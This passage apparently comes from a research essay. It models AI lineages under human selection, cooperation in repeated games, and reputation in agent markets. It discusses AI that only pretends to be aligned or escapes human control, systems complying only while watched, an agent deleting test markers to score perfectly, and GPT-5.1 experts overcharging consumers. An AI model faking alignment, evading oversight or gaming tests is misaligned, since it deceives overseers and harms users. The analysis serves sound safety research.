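The 80/20 split is best only because all the copies face the same state. Suppose instead that each copy serves its own customer and the customers judge independently. In a large lineage, a share $0.8f + 0.2(1-f)$ of the copies then succeeds in every generation. This share is largest when $f = 1$, so every copy should send. When risks are independent in this way, "nature has already taken care of the hedging for us", as Lo's coauthor Ruixun Zhang put it in an MIT Sloan article.

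Most deployments probably lie somewhere in between. A platform's rules apply to all copies at once, while customers differ in what they tolerate. If a generation's state is common with probability $\kappa$, and otherwise each copy draws its own, average logarithmic growth becomes

$$\ln m + \kappa\,[0.8\ln f + 0.2\ln(1-f)] + (1-\kappa)\ln[0.8f + 0.2(1-f)].$$

The best share is 0.80 when $\kappa = 1$, about 0.88 when $\kappa = 1/2$, and about 0.97 when $\kappa = 1/10$. It reaches 1 only when $\kappa = 0$, because even a rare common state can wipe out a lineage whose copies all act alike.

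The result also depends on failed copies leaving no successors. Suppose a copy that breaks the rule keeps a fraction $\eta$ of the successors it would otherwise have left, while a copy that refuses a rewarded task still leaves none. The best share of copies that send is then $0.8/(1-\eta)$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\eta = 0.1$ it is 0.89. With $\eta = 0.2$ it is 1, so a sanction that removes four fifths of a violator's successors is too weak to keep any copy following the rule, even though humans reward the rule a fifth of the time. Conversely, if a copy loses only half its successors by refusing a rewarded task but all of them by breaking the rule, the lineage should always withhold unless humans reward sending more than half the time.

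Small lineages also risk having every copy send in the same generation. If ten copies each send independently with probability 0.8, the chance of this is 11 percent. The mathematics excludes this risk by treating the lineage as infinitely large.

### Learning a rule and losing it

Designers rarely know how often humans will reward each action. Brennan and colleagues therefore study a learner that counts past rewards separately for each kind of situation. After $n$ occasions of one kind, with the task action rewarded on $k$ of them, the learner takes that action with probability $(1+k)/(2+n)$. In a stable environment, this probability converges to the frequency with which humans reward the task, which is zero if they never do. They call the process socialization when humans supply the rewards. Selection can produce the same average behavior without learning if the population starts with a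 suitable mix of lineages, each dividing its choices between the actions in fixed proportions. Lineages whose proportions better match the reward frequencies gain population share, as accurate bettors gain wealth.

The learner can also unlearn withholding. Suppose it has met a situation 100 times and humans always rewarded withholding. It then moves to a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer rewards only finished tasks. Sending takes another 100 exposures to become at least as common as withholding. But if someone checks one copy's decision at each exposure, the first violation, a decision to send, is more likely than not to appear within 12 exposures. With 1,000 human exposures, sending takes 1,000 sandbox exposures to become as common as withholding, and the first violation is more likely than not to appear within 37. After $n$ sandbox exposures, the chance of a violation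 is roughly $n/n_H$, where $n_H$ is the number of human exposures. The expected number of violations over $n$ exposures is therefore about $n^2/(2n_H)$, so the wait for the first one grows only with the square root of $n_H$. Checking 100 copies at once shortens the wait by a factor of about ten.

A designer could remove the forbidden action altogether, and no sandbox could then bring it back. But the designer may have been wrong about the rule. If humans reward sending on 5 percent of occasions, a lineage that can never send lasts 20 occasions on average.

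The network experiments test some of this by training networks on 20,000 generations of human rewards in 144 artificial situations. One network learned to predict which action humans would reward, retraining repeatedly on its whole history, and came close to matching the reward frequencies. Another used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method that strengthens whichever of the network's own actions earned a reward. It moved toward always taking the action that humans rewarded more often, which is best for a single copy but eventually fatal for the lineage. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, so this result gives reason to doubt that their agents would match reward frequencies unless selection also acts between versions.

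Retraining on old experience also helped with the sandbox. After 21 exposures to each sandbox situation, the predicting network that kept its history took the forbidden action 12 percent of the time. A version that trained only on its newest observation took it more than 97 percent of the time after 3.5 exposures. These networks received two numbers and returned a probability, so the experiments illustrate the mathematics but don't show that language models behave the same way. Brennan and colleagues proposed a language-model experiment but did not run it.

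### Why shared benefits are not enough

The document example assumes that humans reward conduct. Lo and Zhao (2026) ask in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* when human support makes helpful behavior spread. In their model, an aligned copy spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed copy spends all of its resources on making more copies.

Suppose one lineage spends 10 percent of its resources maintaining a power grid that its rivals also use but do not help maintain. The helpful lineage grows only 0.9 times as fast as its rivals each generation, regardless of how the grid affects AI as a whole. After 20 generations, its size relative to theirs has fallen to 12 percent of its initial value. A healthier and richer human population does not change this if all lineages benefit from it equally.

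People can change the outcome by directing their help. From time to time a shock, such as a hardware failure or a flaw in shared software, disables every copy in a lineage, and people decide which ones to restore. Take the simplest case, in which people restore exactly the aligned copies and no copy can restore itself. If a share $f$ is aligned, a shock multiplies the lineage by a constant times $f$, and an ordinary generation multiplies it by a constant times $1 - cf$. With a shock probability of $p$, average logarithmic growth is a constant plus

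$$p\ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-cf),$$

which is highest at $f = p/c$ as long as this is no more than 1. If shocks come in 2 percent of generations and helping costs 10 percent, the fastest-growing lineage has 20 percent of its copies helping. They act as insurance, since the lineage gives up some ordinary growth to have survivors that people will bring back.

This insurance loses its value quickly if people make mistakes. Let $s$ be the probability that people restore an aligned copy and $1-s$ the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let $h_A/h_H$ be the lineage's own capacity to restore copies, relative to the human capacity. The best aligned share is then

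$$\frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\cdot\frac{h_A}{h_H},$$

or zero if this is negative. In the same example, 90 percent accuracy cuts the share from 20 percent to about 8, and below about 86 percent accuracy no helpful behavior survives. Even perfect accuracy is not enough once the lineage can do about a fifth of what people can do to restore it.

Rewards in ordinary times can have a larger effect than help after a crisis. If people also give the copies they support extra resources worth a fraction $B$ of a copy's normal output, full alignment grows fastest whenever $(2s-1)B \ge c$. With 90 percent accuracy ($s = 0.9$) and a 10 percent cost of helping ($c = 0.1$), a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters. Without ordinary rewards, selection favored enough alignment to keep the human population from shrinking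 as AI spreads in only 2.4 percent of the draws. With rewards of 20 percent, it did so in 36.4 percent. They warn that these are not probabilities of real outcomes, because nobody has measured the parameters.

The support can also erode. If a lineage gets more protection per unit of resources from repairing itself than from helping people, its best strategy switches abruptly from helping to self-repair. Checking which copies deserve help also takes effort, so if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who check do worse than people who don't, and checking dies out. This last result treats checking as a trait that people inherit over human generations. In practice, companies and regulators can pay people to check, so free riding among individuals need not end it.

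### Why a harsher penalty can select for pretense

Humans can also penalize self-directed AI while they still control how it spreads. In the simplest version of this in Lo and Zhao's model, four types of AI compete without shocks or rewards. The self-directed type does nothing for people, and the compliant type gives up 10 percent of its growth to help them. The display type is also self-directed but gives up 15 percent to look aligned, and the escape type gives up 20 percent to spread through channels that humans don't control. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant copies 10 percent of the time, and they never catch display or escape copies.

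A penalty removes a fraction $\pi$ of a penalized copy's successors. If the self-directed type's growth without penalties is set to 1, its growth with them is $1 - 0.9\pi$ and the compliant type's is $0.9(1-0.1\pi)$. The display and escape types stay at 0.85 and 0.80.

| Type | Growth at penalty 0.1 | Growth at penalty 0.3 | Growth at penalty 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 (fastest) | 0.730 | 0.190 |
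| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 (fastest) | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 (fastest) |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Compliance beats self-direction when the penalty exceeds $0.1/0.81$, or about 0.123, and beats display when the penalty is below $0.05/0.09$, or about 0.556. Real compliance spreads between these limits. Above the upper limit, compliant copies lose so much from false accusations that copies do better by only pretending to comply.

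The upper limit comes from errors in evaluation, and better evaluation can remove it. If the error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, compliance grows fastest at every penalty above about 0.11. If it rises to about 27 percent, no penalty makes compliance grow fastest. The limit also disappears if evaluators catch display as often as they wrongly accuse compliant copies, because display then costs more than compliance and runs the same risk. The example suggests that raising penalties is dangerous when pretenders pass the test more reliably than honest systems do, but it gives little reason to keep penalties mild in general.

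Compliance may not last once humans lose control. Suppose helping reduces a copy's reproduction by 5 percent per AI generation, people no longer support aligned copies more than others, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. After one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned copies to self-directed ones falls to about 8 percent of its starting value. If the penalties had selected only for the appearance of alignment, the copies would not have been aligned in the first place.

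### How learning and search speed up adaptation

So far, lineages have changed mostly because some leave more copies than others, but AI systems can also pass on what they learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways of adjusting to a sudden change that raises the best share of copies taking one of two actions from 0.40 to 0.60. One agent in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the right share, and the rest belong to an outdated one.

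Under Darwinian adaptation, neither lineage changes its behavior, so the population adapts only as the better lineage spreads. Under Lamarckian adaptation, the outdated lineage closes 10 percent of its remaining gap in each generation and passes on the improvement. Under agent-directed adaptation, the outdated lineage first creates one or more variants of itself, each closing a random part of the gap, up to one half. An evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

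| Mechanism | Average generations until 99 percent of the lost growth is recovered |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

Lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so recovering 99 percent of that growth requires shrinking the gap to a tenth of its original size. Closing 10 percent of the remaining gap each generation does this in 22 generations. The Darwinian population recovers only after a very rare lineage takes over. The logarithm of that lineage's size relative to the outdated one rises by only 0.081 per generation on average, so the lineage takes about 141 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to nine in ten.

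The ranking holds in the long run only if learning closes more than about 7.8 percent of the gap per generation. Slower learning still removes the long initial wait, but it shrinks the advantage that lets the better lineage spread. More importantly, the model assumes that learning and search always move toward the right answer, so the ranking compares speeds and does not show whether a real system would find the right direction.

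Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a wrong target. The agents approach it just as fast as they approached the right one, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection on actual results can still correct the population if some lineage already has the right behavior, but it may take a long time. If the evaluator aims for 0.55 when the right share is 0.60, the correct lineage has an advantage of only about 0.005 nats per generation and takes about 1,800 generations to grow from one agent in 10,000 to half the population. As an example of selection toward a wrong target, Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. One descendant got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on.

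### Agents that anticipate selection

None of these models requires an agent to understand that humans reward, restore or penalize copies. An extension in Brennan and Lo (2012), *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, adds intelligence but defines it as any ability that increases an individual's genetic success. Such an ability need not involve foresight. In the penalty example, copies inherit their type, display or escape, and do not choose it.

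Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection pressures, deliberately change their behavior, or influence the institutions that evaluate them. Such a system could comply only while evaluators are watching. Understanding selection would give it a reason to do this only if it also wanted more copies of itself, or wanted something that more copies would help it achieve.

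Foresight could also undermine the insurance argument, which assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently. If they coordinate so that all of them help or none do, the lineage can no longer keep a few helpful copies as insurance. In the example with 90 percent accuracy and no self-repair, the best share of aligned copies falls from about 8 percent to zero. Copies of one model may act alike even without planning to, because they respond to the same prompt in the same way.

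## How repeated meetings sustain cooperation, and how anonymity removes it

The lineages in the last section grew or shrank without any copy responding to what another had done, but retaliation requires agents that respond to each other. The two dataset-swapping agents could sustain cooperation at a discount factor of 0.9 because each threatened to defect forever if the other cheated. The same reasoning shows how impatient they can be before the threat fails, and what happens to the threat as the number of agents grows.

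### The threshold for permanent retaliation

Sending junk gains an agent 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) and costs it 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). These losses have a discounted value of $2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = 2\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

$$2 \le \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the discount factor is the chance of another round, a 50% chance is enough to sustain cooperation. In general, the threshold is the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the payoff from cheating and the punishment payoff, here $(5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$. If the payoff from cheating were 9, the threshold would rise to 0.75.

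The threat of future defection is credible because once both agents expect defection, neither can do better than to defect. But the threat fails if both know which round is the last. Neither has any future cooperation to lose in that round, so both defect. This means they have no future cooperation to lose in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

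### What the folk theorem allows

Permanent retaliation can support many outcomes besides steady cooperation, and the folk theorem describes which ones. Each player's minimum is the highest payoff it can secure when all the others try to hold it down, which is 1 in the dataset swap. If players are patient enough and see every action, then any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, including by alternating between outcomes, is the result of some subgame perfect equilibrium, as long as every player gets more than its minimum. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, credits this version to Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986). The theorem also requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently, so that the others can punish one player without all payoffs moving together.

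The theorem is so general that it predicts very little. Suppose two agents both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds the first sends junk and the second still sends a good file. The first averages about 4 per round and the second about 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, the pattern is an equilibrium whenever the discount factor is at least 0.84. The second agent accepts being exploited because permanent defection would give it only 1 per round. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so a developer who knows that its agents are patient and well informed still can't tell whether they will cooperate or which will gain most.

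### Errors and weak signals

Real agents make mistakes, and others may take a mistake for cheating. Suppose a good file has a 5 percent chance of arriving corrupted, and both agents can see which files were bad but not why. Assume the payoff table already includes the average loss from such accidents. When both agents send good files, at least one arrives corrupted in about 10 percent of rounds, so under permanent retaliation cooperation lasts about ten rounds and then ends forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agents average 2.07 per round, compared with 2.71 if they instead defect for two rounds after a bad file and then start afresh. In a noisy setting, the best punishment is often the mildest one that still deters cheating, and here one round would be too little.

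Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that a version of the folk theorem holds when players see only noisy signals of one another's actions, as long as everyone sees the same signals. The signals must make each player's deviations statistically detectable and distinguishable from any other player's. The signals can be very weak, because patient players can attach large future consequences to them. But Wolitzky points out that weaker signals require higher discount factors, and that a fixed set of signals becomes less informative about each player as the number of players grows.

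### One cheat among many agents

If every agent sees every action, the threshold for cooperation doesn't have to rise with the number of agents. It does rise if only the victim retaliates. Suppose $N$ agents swap datasets in randomly chosen pairs, recognize their partners, and defect forever against anyone who has cheated them personally. A cheat still gains 2 now, but it meets its victim again with a probability of only $1/(N-1)$ in each later round. Cooperation therefore requires

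$$2 \le \frac{2\delta}{(1-\delta)(N-1)}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The threshold discount factor for cooperation is 0.5 for 2 agents, 0.9 for 10 and 0.99 for 100. If the discount factor is the chance of another round, agents must expect to play at least as many rounds as there are agents. With 10,000 agents the threshold is 0.9999, so for most practical purposes the market works as if it were anonymous, even though every agent remembers every partner.

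A public record brings the threshold back to 0.5 for any $N$, because every later partner can punish the cheat. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved a folk theorem for communities in which each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a license, that changes according to fixed rules. If a record shows only who defected, an agent that punishes a cheat by defecting looks like a cheat too, so the record must distinguish justified defection from the original offense.

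Partners must also check the record for it to sustain cooperation. Suppose each partner checks with probability $r$ and cooperates if it doesn't check. An agent that keeps cheating after getting a bad record then averages $5-4r$ per round, and honesty is better only if $\delta r \ge 1/2$. If fewer than half of partners check, no amount of patience sustains cooperation. Checking takes effort and brings no benefit while everyone is honest, so a platform may do better to show the record automatically.

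But patience can make up for infrequent detection. Suppose victims can't judge quality, but a platform audits each trade with probability $a$ and publishes any cheating it finds. Cheating then leads to the later losses only with probability $a$, so honesty is optimal if $\delta \ge 1/(1+a)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, auditing about 1 percent of trades is enough.

Records built from users' ratings can also miss cheating, because cheated users may be reluctant to complain if they expect a bad rating in return. Wolitzky describes a study of eBay trades from 2006 and 2007 in which sellers often waited for a buyer's rating before giving their own, especially when both ratings were negative. This pattern suggests that sellers retaliated. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings.

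### Punishing a cheat nobody can identify

Punishment by agents other than the victim is called community enforcement, and it can work even when nobody recognizes anybody. In a strategy that Kandori proposed, each agent cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. A cheat turns its partner into a defector, the two of them turn two more, and the number of defectors roughly doubles each round until few cooperators remain. The cheat then suffers along with everyone else. For the dataset payoffs, the lowest discount factors at which each kind of punishment can deter cheating are approximately these:

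| Number of agents | Only the victim retaliates | Defection spreads anonymously | Everyone sees a public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Contagion does surprisingly well because the number of defectors grows quickly by doubling. But an agent that meets its first defector may not want to spread the defection, since this hastens a collapse that will hurt it too. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains that under Kandori's strategy the agent will spread it only if it loses enough by cooperating with a defector, and that in a large population the required loss becomes implausibly large. Under this strategy, a single mistake also destroys cooperation permanently.

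Glenn Ellison solved both problems in 1994 by making the punishment milder. After each round, a random signal that everyone sees may declare an amnesty, which returns all agents to cooperation. Amnesties are just frequent enough that an agent who has seen only cooperation is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An agent who has met a defector then prefers to defect, because defection is already spreading and one more defector makes less difference. With 100 agents and a discount factor of 0.99, this requires an amnesty in about 10 percent of rounds. Small independent errors do little damage, since each episode of defection lasts about ten rounds on average. Ellison also showed that sufficiently patient agents can sustain cooperation without the shared signal.

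These strategies rely on defection being the best reply whether the other player cooperates or defects. That isn't true for a buyer, who after one bad delivery has little reason to think that other sellers are also bad. The buyer therefore keeps buying, and the punishment never spreads. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) nevertheless proves the folk theorem for almost any game between anonymous, randomly matched players, without records or communication. In one part of the proof, a single designated player defects for a long stretch while the rest cooperate. If somebody else defects too, the others can eventually tell from their own meetings that there are two defectors.

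It is hard to imagine a real population coordinating on such a scheme, and a small change to the model rules out cooperation altogether. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation fails in anonymous populations where a few members always defect, because a rational agent can imitate one of them. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of being unconditional defectors. The probability of exactly 10 defectors is 12.6 percent, and the probability of exactly 11 is 11.4 percent. If there are 10 and a rational agent also decides to defect forever, the population looks as if it has 11, which is almost as likely. Any strategy that punished this severely would also punish chance variation in the number of defectors. For AI agents, a few badly configured or malicious deployments would create the problem.

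Visible identities help only if agents can gather enough information about one another. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, found that cooperation still fails when the population is large relative to the agents' patience. Splitting into smaller groups can restore it, but agents then miss some profitable trades. Gossip can also sustain cooperation. Wolitzky reports that if partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they trade, cooperation needs $(1-\delta)\log N$ to be small, whereas with personal experience alone it needs $(1-\delta)N$ to be small. Software agents can exchange long lists of opinions with almost no effort, so gossip may be more practical for them than for people, provided they report their opinions honestly.

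### When single agents stop mattering

Agents in random matching see what their partners did, but in many markets they see only a total or a price. Green and, in 1990, Hamid Sabourian studied repeated games in which one player's action has almost no effect on what others observe. In these games, every equilibrium comes close to the short-sighted play of an anonymous market as the number of players grows and the discount factor stays fixed.

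Green and Sabourian assumed that a single player has little effect. Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky (2000, 2001) derived this from noise in each player's own results. Suppose $N$ agents should each contribute some computing time to a shared pool, each contribution has a 10 percent chance of failing by accident, and the platform announces only whether at least 90 percent arrived. The number of contributions that arrive has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{N}$, so the chance that one agent's contribution decides the announcement is about $0.4/(0.3\sqrt{N})$, or 13 percent for 100 agents and 1.3 percent for 10,000. An agent that shirks keeps all the computing time it should have contributed and only rarely triggers a punishment.

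Punishing everyone after a missed target also causes false alarms, because accidents alone cause a miss about half the time. A lower target would cause fewer false alarms, but one agent's contribution would then matter even less to whether the group meets it. According to Wolitzky, purely collective punishments work only if $1-\delta$ shrinks almost exponentially as the population grows, which practically rules them out.

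The limit is looser when agents can be rewarded and punished individually. If the public signal carries $K$ bits of information per round, cooperation breaks down when $(1-\delta)N/K$ is large. A price carries roughly the same number of bits whether ten agents or ten thousand produced it, so the information per agent falls toward zero as the population grows. A log with an entry for every account grows with the population, so a platform with a million agents and a readable log can sustain cooperation that would break down among a few hundred agents who see only a price.

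### New names for old agents

A public record sustains cooperation only if an agent that cheats can't discard its record by changing its name. On many online platforms, users can leave and return under a new name, so an agent with a bad record can always do at least as well as a newcomer. If the agents in the dataset swap cooperated with every newcomer, an agent could cheat, change its name and cheat again, earning 5 in every round.

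Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that communities can deter members from cheating and rejoining under new names by imposing dues on newcomers. Suppose a newcomer must send a good file in its first round and receive junk in return. With a discount factor of 0.9, an established agent that cheats and rejoins gets 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 29.3. Honesty gives it 30, so one round of dues is just enough to deter cheating. Honest newcomers must also pay these dues because the community can't distinguish them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick also found that if agents sometimes make mistakes, cheap pseudonyms cap average payoffs however patient the agents are, though dues can bring payoffs close to that cap.

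Copying an agent and registering it under a new name can be cheaper than opening a new business. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent an identifier and a public history of feedback, but the agent's owner can register another identifier. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models what reputation can achieve in such a market. In the model, better and longer records bring an agent more business. Each period, the agent can either serve customers honestly and earn a fee on that business, or steal part of the money entrusted to it and start again with a poor record.

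A good reputation raises both the income from honesty and the amount available to steal. If reputations change very slowly, the balance between the two is simple. Let $f$ be the fee and $\theta$ the share that the agent can steal, both per unit of business. A stream of fees is worth $f/(1-\delta)$, so a better reputation makes stealing relatively more attractive if

$$\theta(1-\delta) > f.$$

In the paper's baseline, an agent can steal 70 percent of its business now or earn a 6 percent fee each period. If its business is 100 and the discount factor is 0.95, the fees are worth 120, compared with 70 from stealing, and honesty is best at every level of reputation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fees are worth only 60. A small agent still stays honest because starting again has a fixed cost, but stealing becomes the better choice once its business exceeds about 45 percent of the maximum.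 Customers who rely on reputation alone would then give the most money to the agents with the strongest incentive to steal it.

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals can correct this. If the deposited capital would otherwise earn 3 percent per period and the discount factor is 0.9, a deposit of about 8 percent of current business is enough to make honesty the best choice at every size. Gatta and colleagues also find that larger deposits reduce the effort honest agents put into quality, because deposits make additional business less profitable. In their numerical solutions, forcing a cheat to start over under a new identity generally deters more than letting it continue with a damaged record, because the damaged record keeps part of its value. The simple formula becomes less accurate as reputations change faster, and the model includes no strategic customers and no data from actual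 agent markets. Its most useful lesson is probably that a platform should limit how much money an agent can hold at once, or require a deposit that grows with the amount.

### What language-model agents do when they meet again

In two experiments from 2026, language-model agents traded repeatedly. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which agents hired one another for work such as data analysis and document editing. It had 25 agents with five different skills, running on five models, and each run lasted 24 rounds. Agents could not do their own tasks, so they posted them, chose among sealed bids and inspected the finished work. The contractor was guaranteed half the agreed price, and the agent that had posted the task decided how much of the other half to pay. If the two agents met only once, a hiring agent that cared only about money would always keep that half.

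Most agents did not underpay. Across ten runs, they paid less than 95 percent of the agreed price for 14 percent of the adequate work. With trade, each completed task produced 1.58 times as much value, net of computing costs, as when agents did their own tasks. Agents often traded in both directions with the same partner, far more often than the 8 percent expected by chance. Those that paid others more fully tended to finish richer (correlation 0.44).

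These patterns fit a repeated game, but the experiment can't show that fear of losing future business caused them, because it had no condition in which agents traded without memory or payment records. Models may pay in full because their training inclines them to keep agreements, and two agents with complementary skills would have reason to trade in both directions even if neither worried about cheating. Some of the underpayment was probably also honest error. For work that scored above zero but below half marks, quality and payment were only weakly correlated (0.16).

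The market also included selection: every six rounds, the software removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. When Liu and colleagues replaced three agents every three rounds, six times the original rate, both quality and wealth fell sharply. In a repeated game, shorter expected relationships would have this effect, but the disruption of constantly replacing workers might too. In another condition, where agents could see which model their counterparts ran on, trade between different models collapsed, and quality and wealth did not improve overall. Unlike knowing a partner's record, knowing its model can tell an agent whom to avoid without giving that partner any reason to behave better.

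The second experiment did vary whether agents could recognize one another. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to play four experts and four consumers in each market. A consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. The expert can apply a treatment that costs it 6 and solves either problem, or one that costs it 2 and solves only the small one. A solution is worth 10 to the consumer. A consumer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. In the version without legal safeguards, an expert can apply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

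When the agents met only once, consumers stayed away and this market collapsed, unless the prompts told experts to maximize the total payoff of both sides. When the same agents played 16 rounds, prices fell and most consumers entered within a few rounds. But experts kept cheating if they had no special instructions or were told to maximize their own payoff. The table shows the results for repeated markets without safeguards, with 15 markets in each condition. It also includes human results from a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter with nearly the same rules.

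| Who played the experts | Big problems given the cheap treatment, experts unrecognizable | Same, experts recognizable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| People | 73% | 64% |

Consumers returned to the market even when the experts' labels changed at random every round. They couldn't retaliate against a particular expert in that condition, so retaliation can't explain their return. Falling prices explain it better, and Erlei and Meub conclude that the consumers looked mainly at prices and gave little attention to the experts' incentives.

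Recognition had no consistent effect on what consumers earned. With experts that had no stated objective, the four consumers together earned 184 over 16 rounds when they could recognize experts and 103 when they could not. With self-interested experts, they earned 55 with recognition and 160 without it. They would have earned 102 by staying out altogether, so the consumers who could recognize self-interested experts kept buying at a loss from experts they could have avoided. Consumers could tell from their own payoffs when a big problem remained unsolved, but they mostly did not use this information to punish the expert.

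The persistent cheating is consistent with the theory. Everyone knew that round 16 was the last, so perfectly rational, self-interested experts would have cheated throughout. Human experts also knew which round was the last, but they cheated somewhat less when consumers could recognize them. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and newer models may use the information better. Prompts changed behavior far more than recognition did. When Erlei and Meub told experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, the experts gave the cheap treatment for less than 5 percent of big problems, with or without recognition.

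## How agents anticipate one another

A threat of retaliation deters only an agent that anticipates it. Agents can anticipate one another in at least three ways. An agent can predict the other's next move and choose the best reply. It can infer the other's whole strategy and work out how its own moves will affect the other's later ones. Or, if it has access to the other agent's program, it can read the code or run it. These methods can lead to different behavior in the same game, and better prediction doesn't always mean more cooperation.

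### Predicting a move or inferring a strategy

Suppose the other agent in the dataset swap plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's last move. An agent that predicts only the next move expects a good file in round 1, and its best reply is to send junk, which earns 5 instead of 3. In round 2 it correctly expects junk and sends junk again, earning 1 instead of 0. Because defection is the best reply to either move, its predictions don't change what it does, and it can go on predicting perfectly and defecting forever.

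An agent that has inferred tit-for-tat can compare whole plans. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth the following:

| Plan against tit-for-tat | Payoffs by round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 14.0 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 26.3 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 5, 0, 3, 3, … | 29.3 |
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 30.0 |

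Cooperation is the best plan here by a small margin. The agent would defect against a partner that always cooperates, because defecting would yield 50. Inferring the other agent's strategy therefore supports cooperation only if that strategy reduces the payoff from defecting.

Strategies are also harder to learn than moves. As long as both agents cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim and unconditional cooperation look alike. An agent could distinguish them by defecting once, but this would lower its payoff by 0.7 against tit-for-tat and by 16 against grim. An agent that suspects its partner is playing grim therefore has a reason not to test this, and may never find out whether its suspicion is correct.

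### Learning from beliefs

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that agents don't have to start with the right guess about one another's strategies. In their model, each player sees every move and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which strategies the others might be using. It then plays the best reply to those beliefs, taking later rounds into account. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), such players learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each initially gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

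Bayes' rule treats hypotheses the way the betting market treated traders, so a hypothesis that starts with no weight never gains any. If the true strategy starts with weight $w$, the forecasting errors over the whole game, measured in relative entropy, have an expected total of at most

$$\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

With $w = 0.001$ this is 6.9 nats. The coin-flipper in the shipment market was off by 0.082 nats a round, so an agent can expect to make forecasts that bad in at most 84 rounds, however long the game lasts.

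The agent may still be wrong about what would follow a move it never makes. The result holds anyway, because an agent that cooperates out of a mistaken fear that its partner plays the grim strategy behaves exactly as it would in an equilibrium where its partner did play it. But the equilibrium need not be cooperative. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) notes that short-sighted learners converge to a Nash equilibrium of the single round, which in the dataset swap is mutual defection.

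The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy when the other players are learning too. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If neither randomizes and each predicts the other correctly, both should win every round, which is impossible. John Nachbar proved a general theorem about this conflict in 1997. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version for games in which no action is dominant. Under some further conditions, no set of strategies can include simple variations of its members, always contain a nearly best reply, and still let the agents learn to predict one another. This version does not apply to the dataset swap because defection is dominant in a single round.

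Randomizing doesn't reliably solve the problem. A rational agent randomizes in matching pennies only if it expects the same payoff from heads and tails. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that small random changes to the payoffs almost always remove this indifference, and the players then fail to learn to predict one another. The 2025 paper gets around these results by giving all players a shared "reflective oracle", an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely but can't determine how close the approximation is, so the result is better evidence that a grain of truth is possible than that real agents have one.

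### A theorem for agents that sample their beliefs

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (March 2026), Kang adapted this theory to language models. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so Kang doesn't assume that they find the best reply to all their beliefs at once. A "reasonably reasoning" agent can instead draw one possible opponent strategy at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and play the best reply to that strategy.

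If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives strategy $g$ probability $p_g$, this shortcut costs at most

$$1 - \sum_g p_g^2,$$

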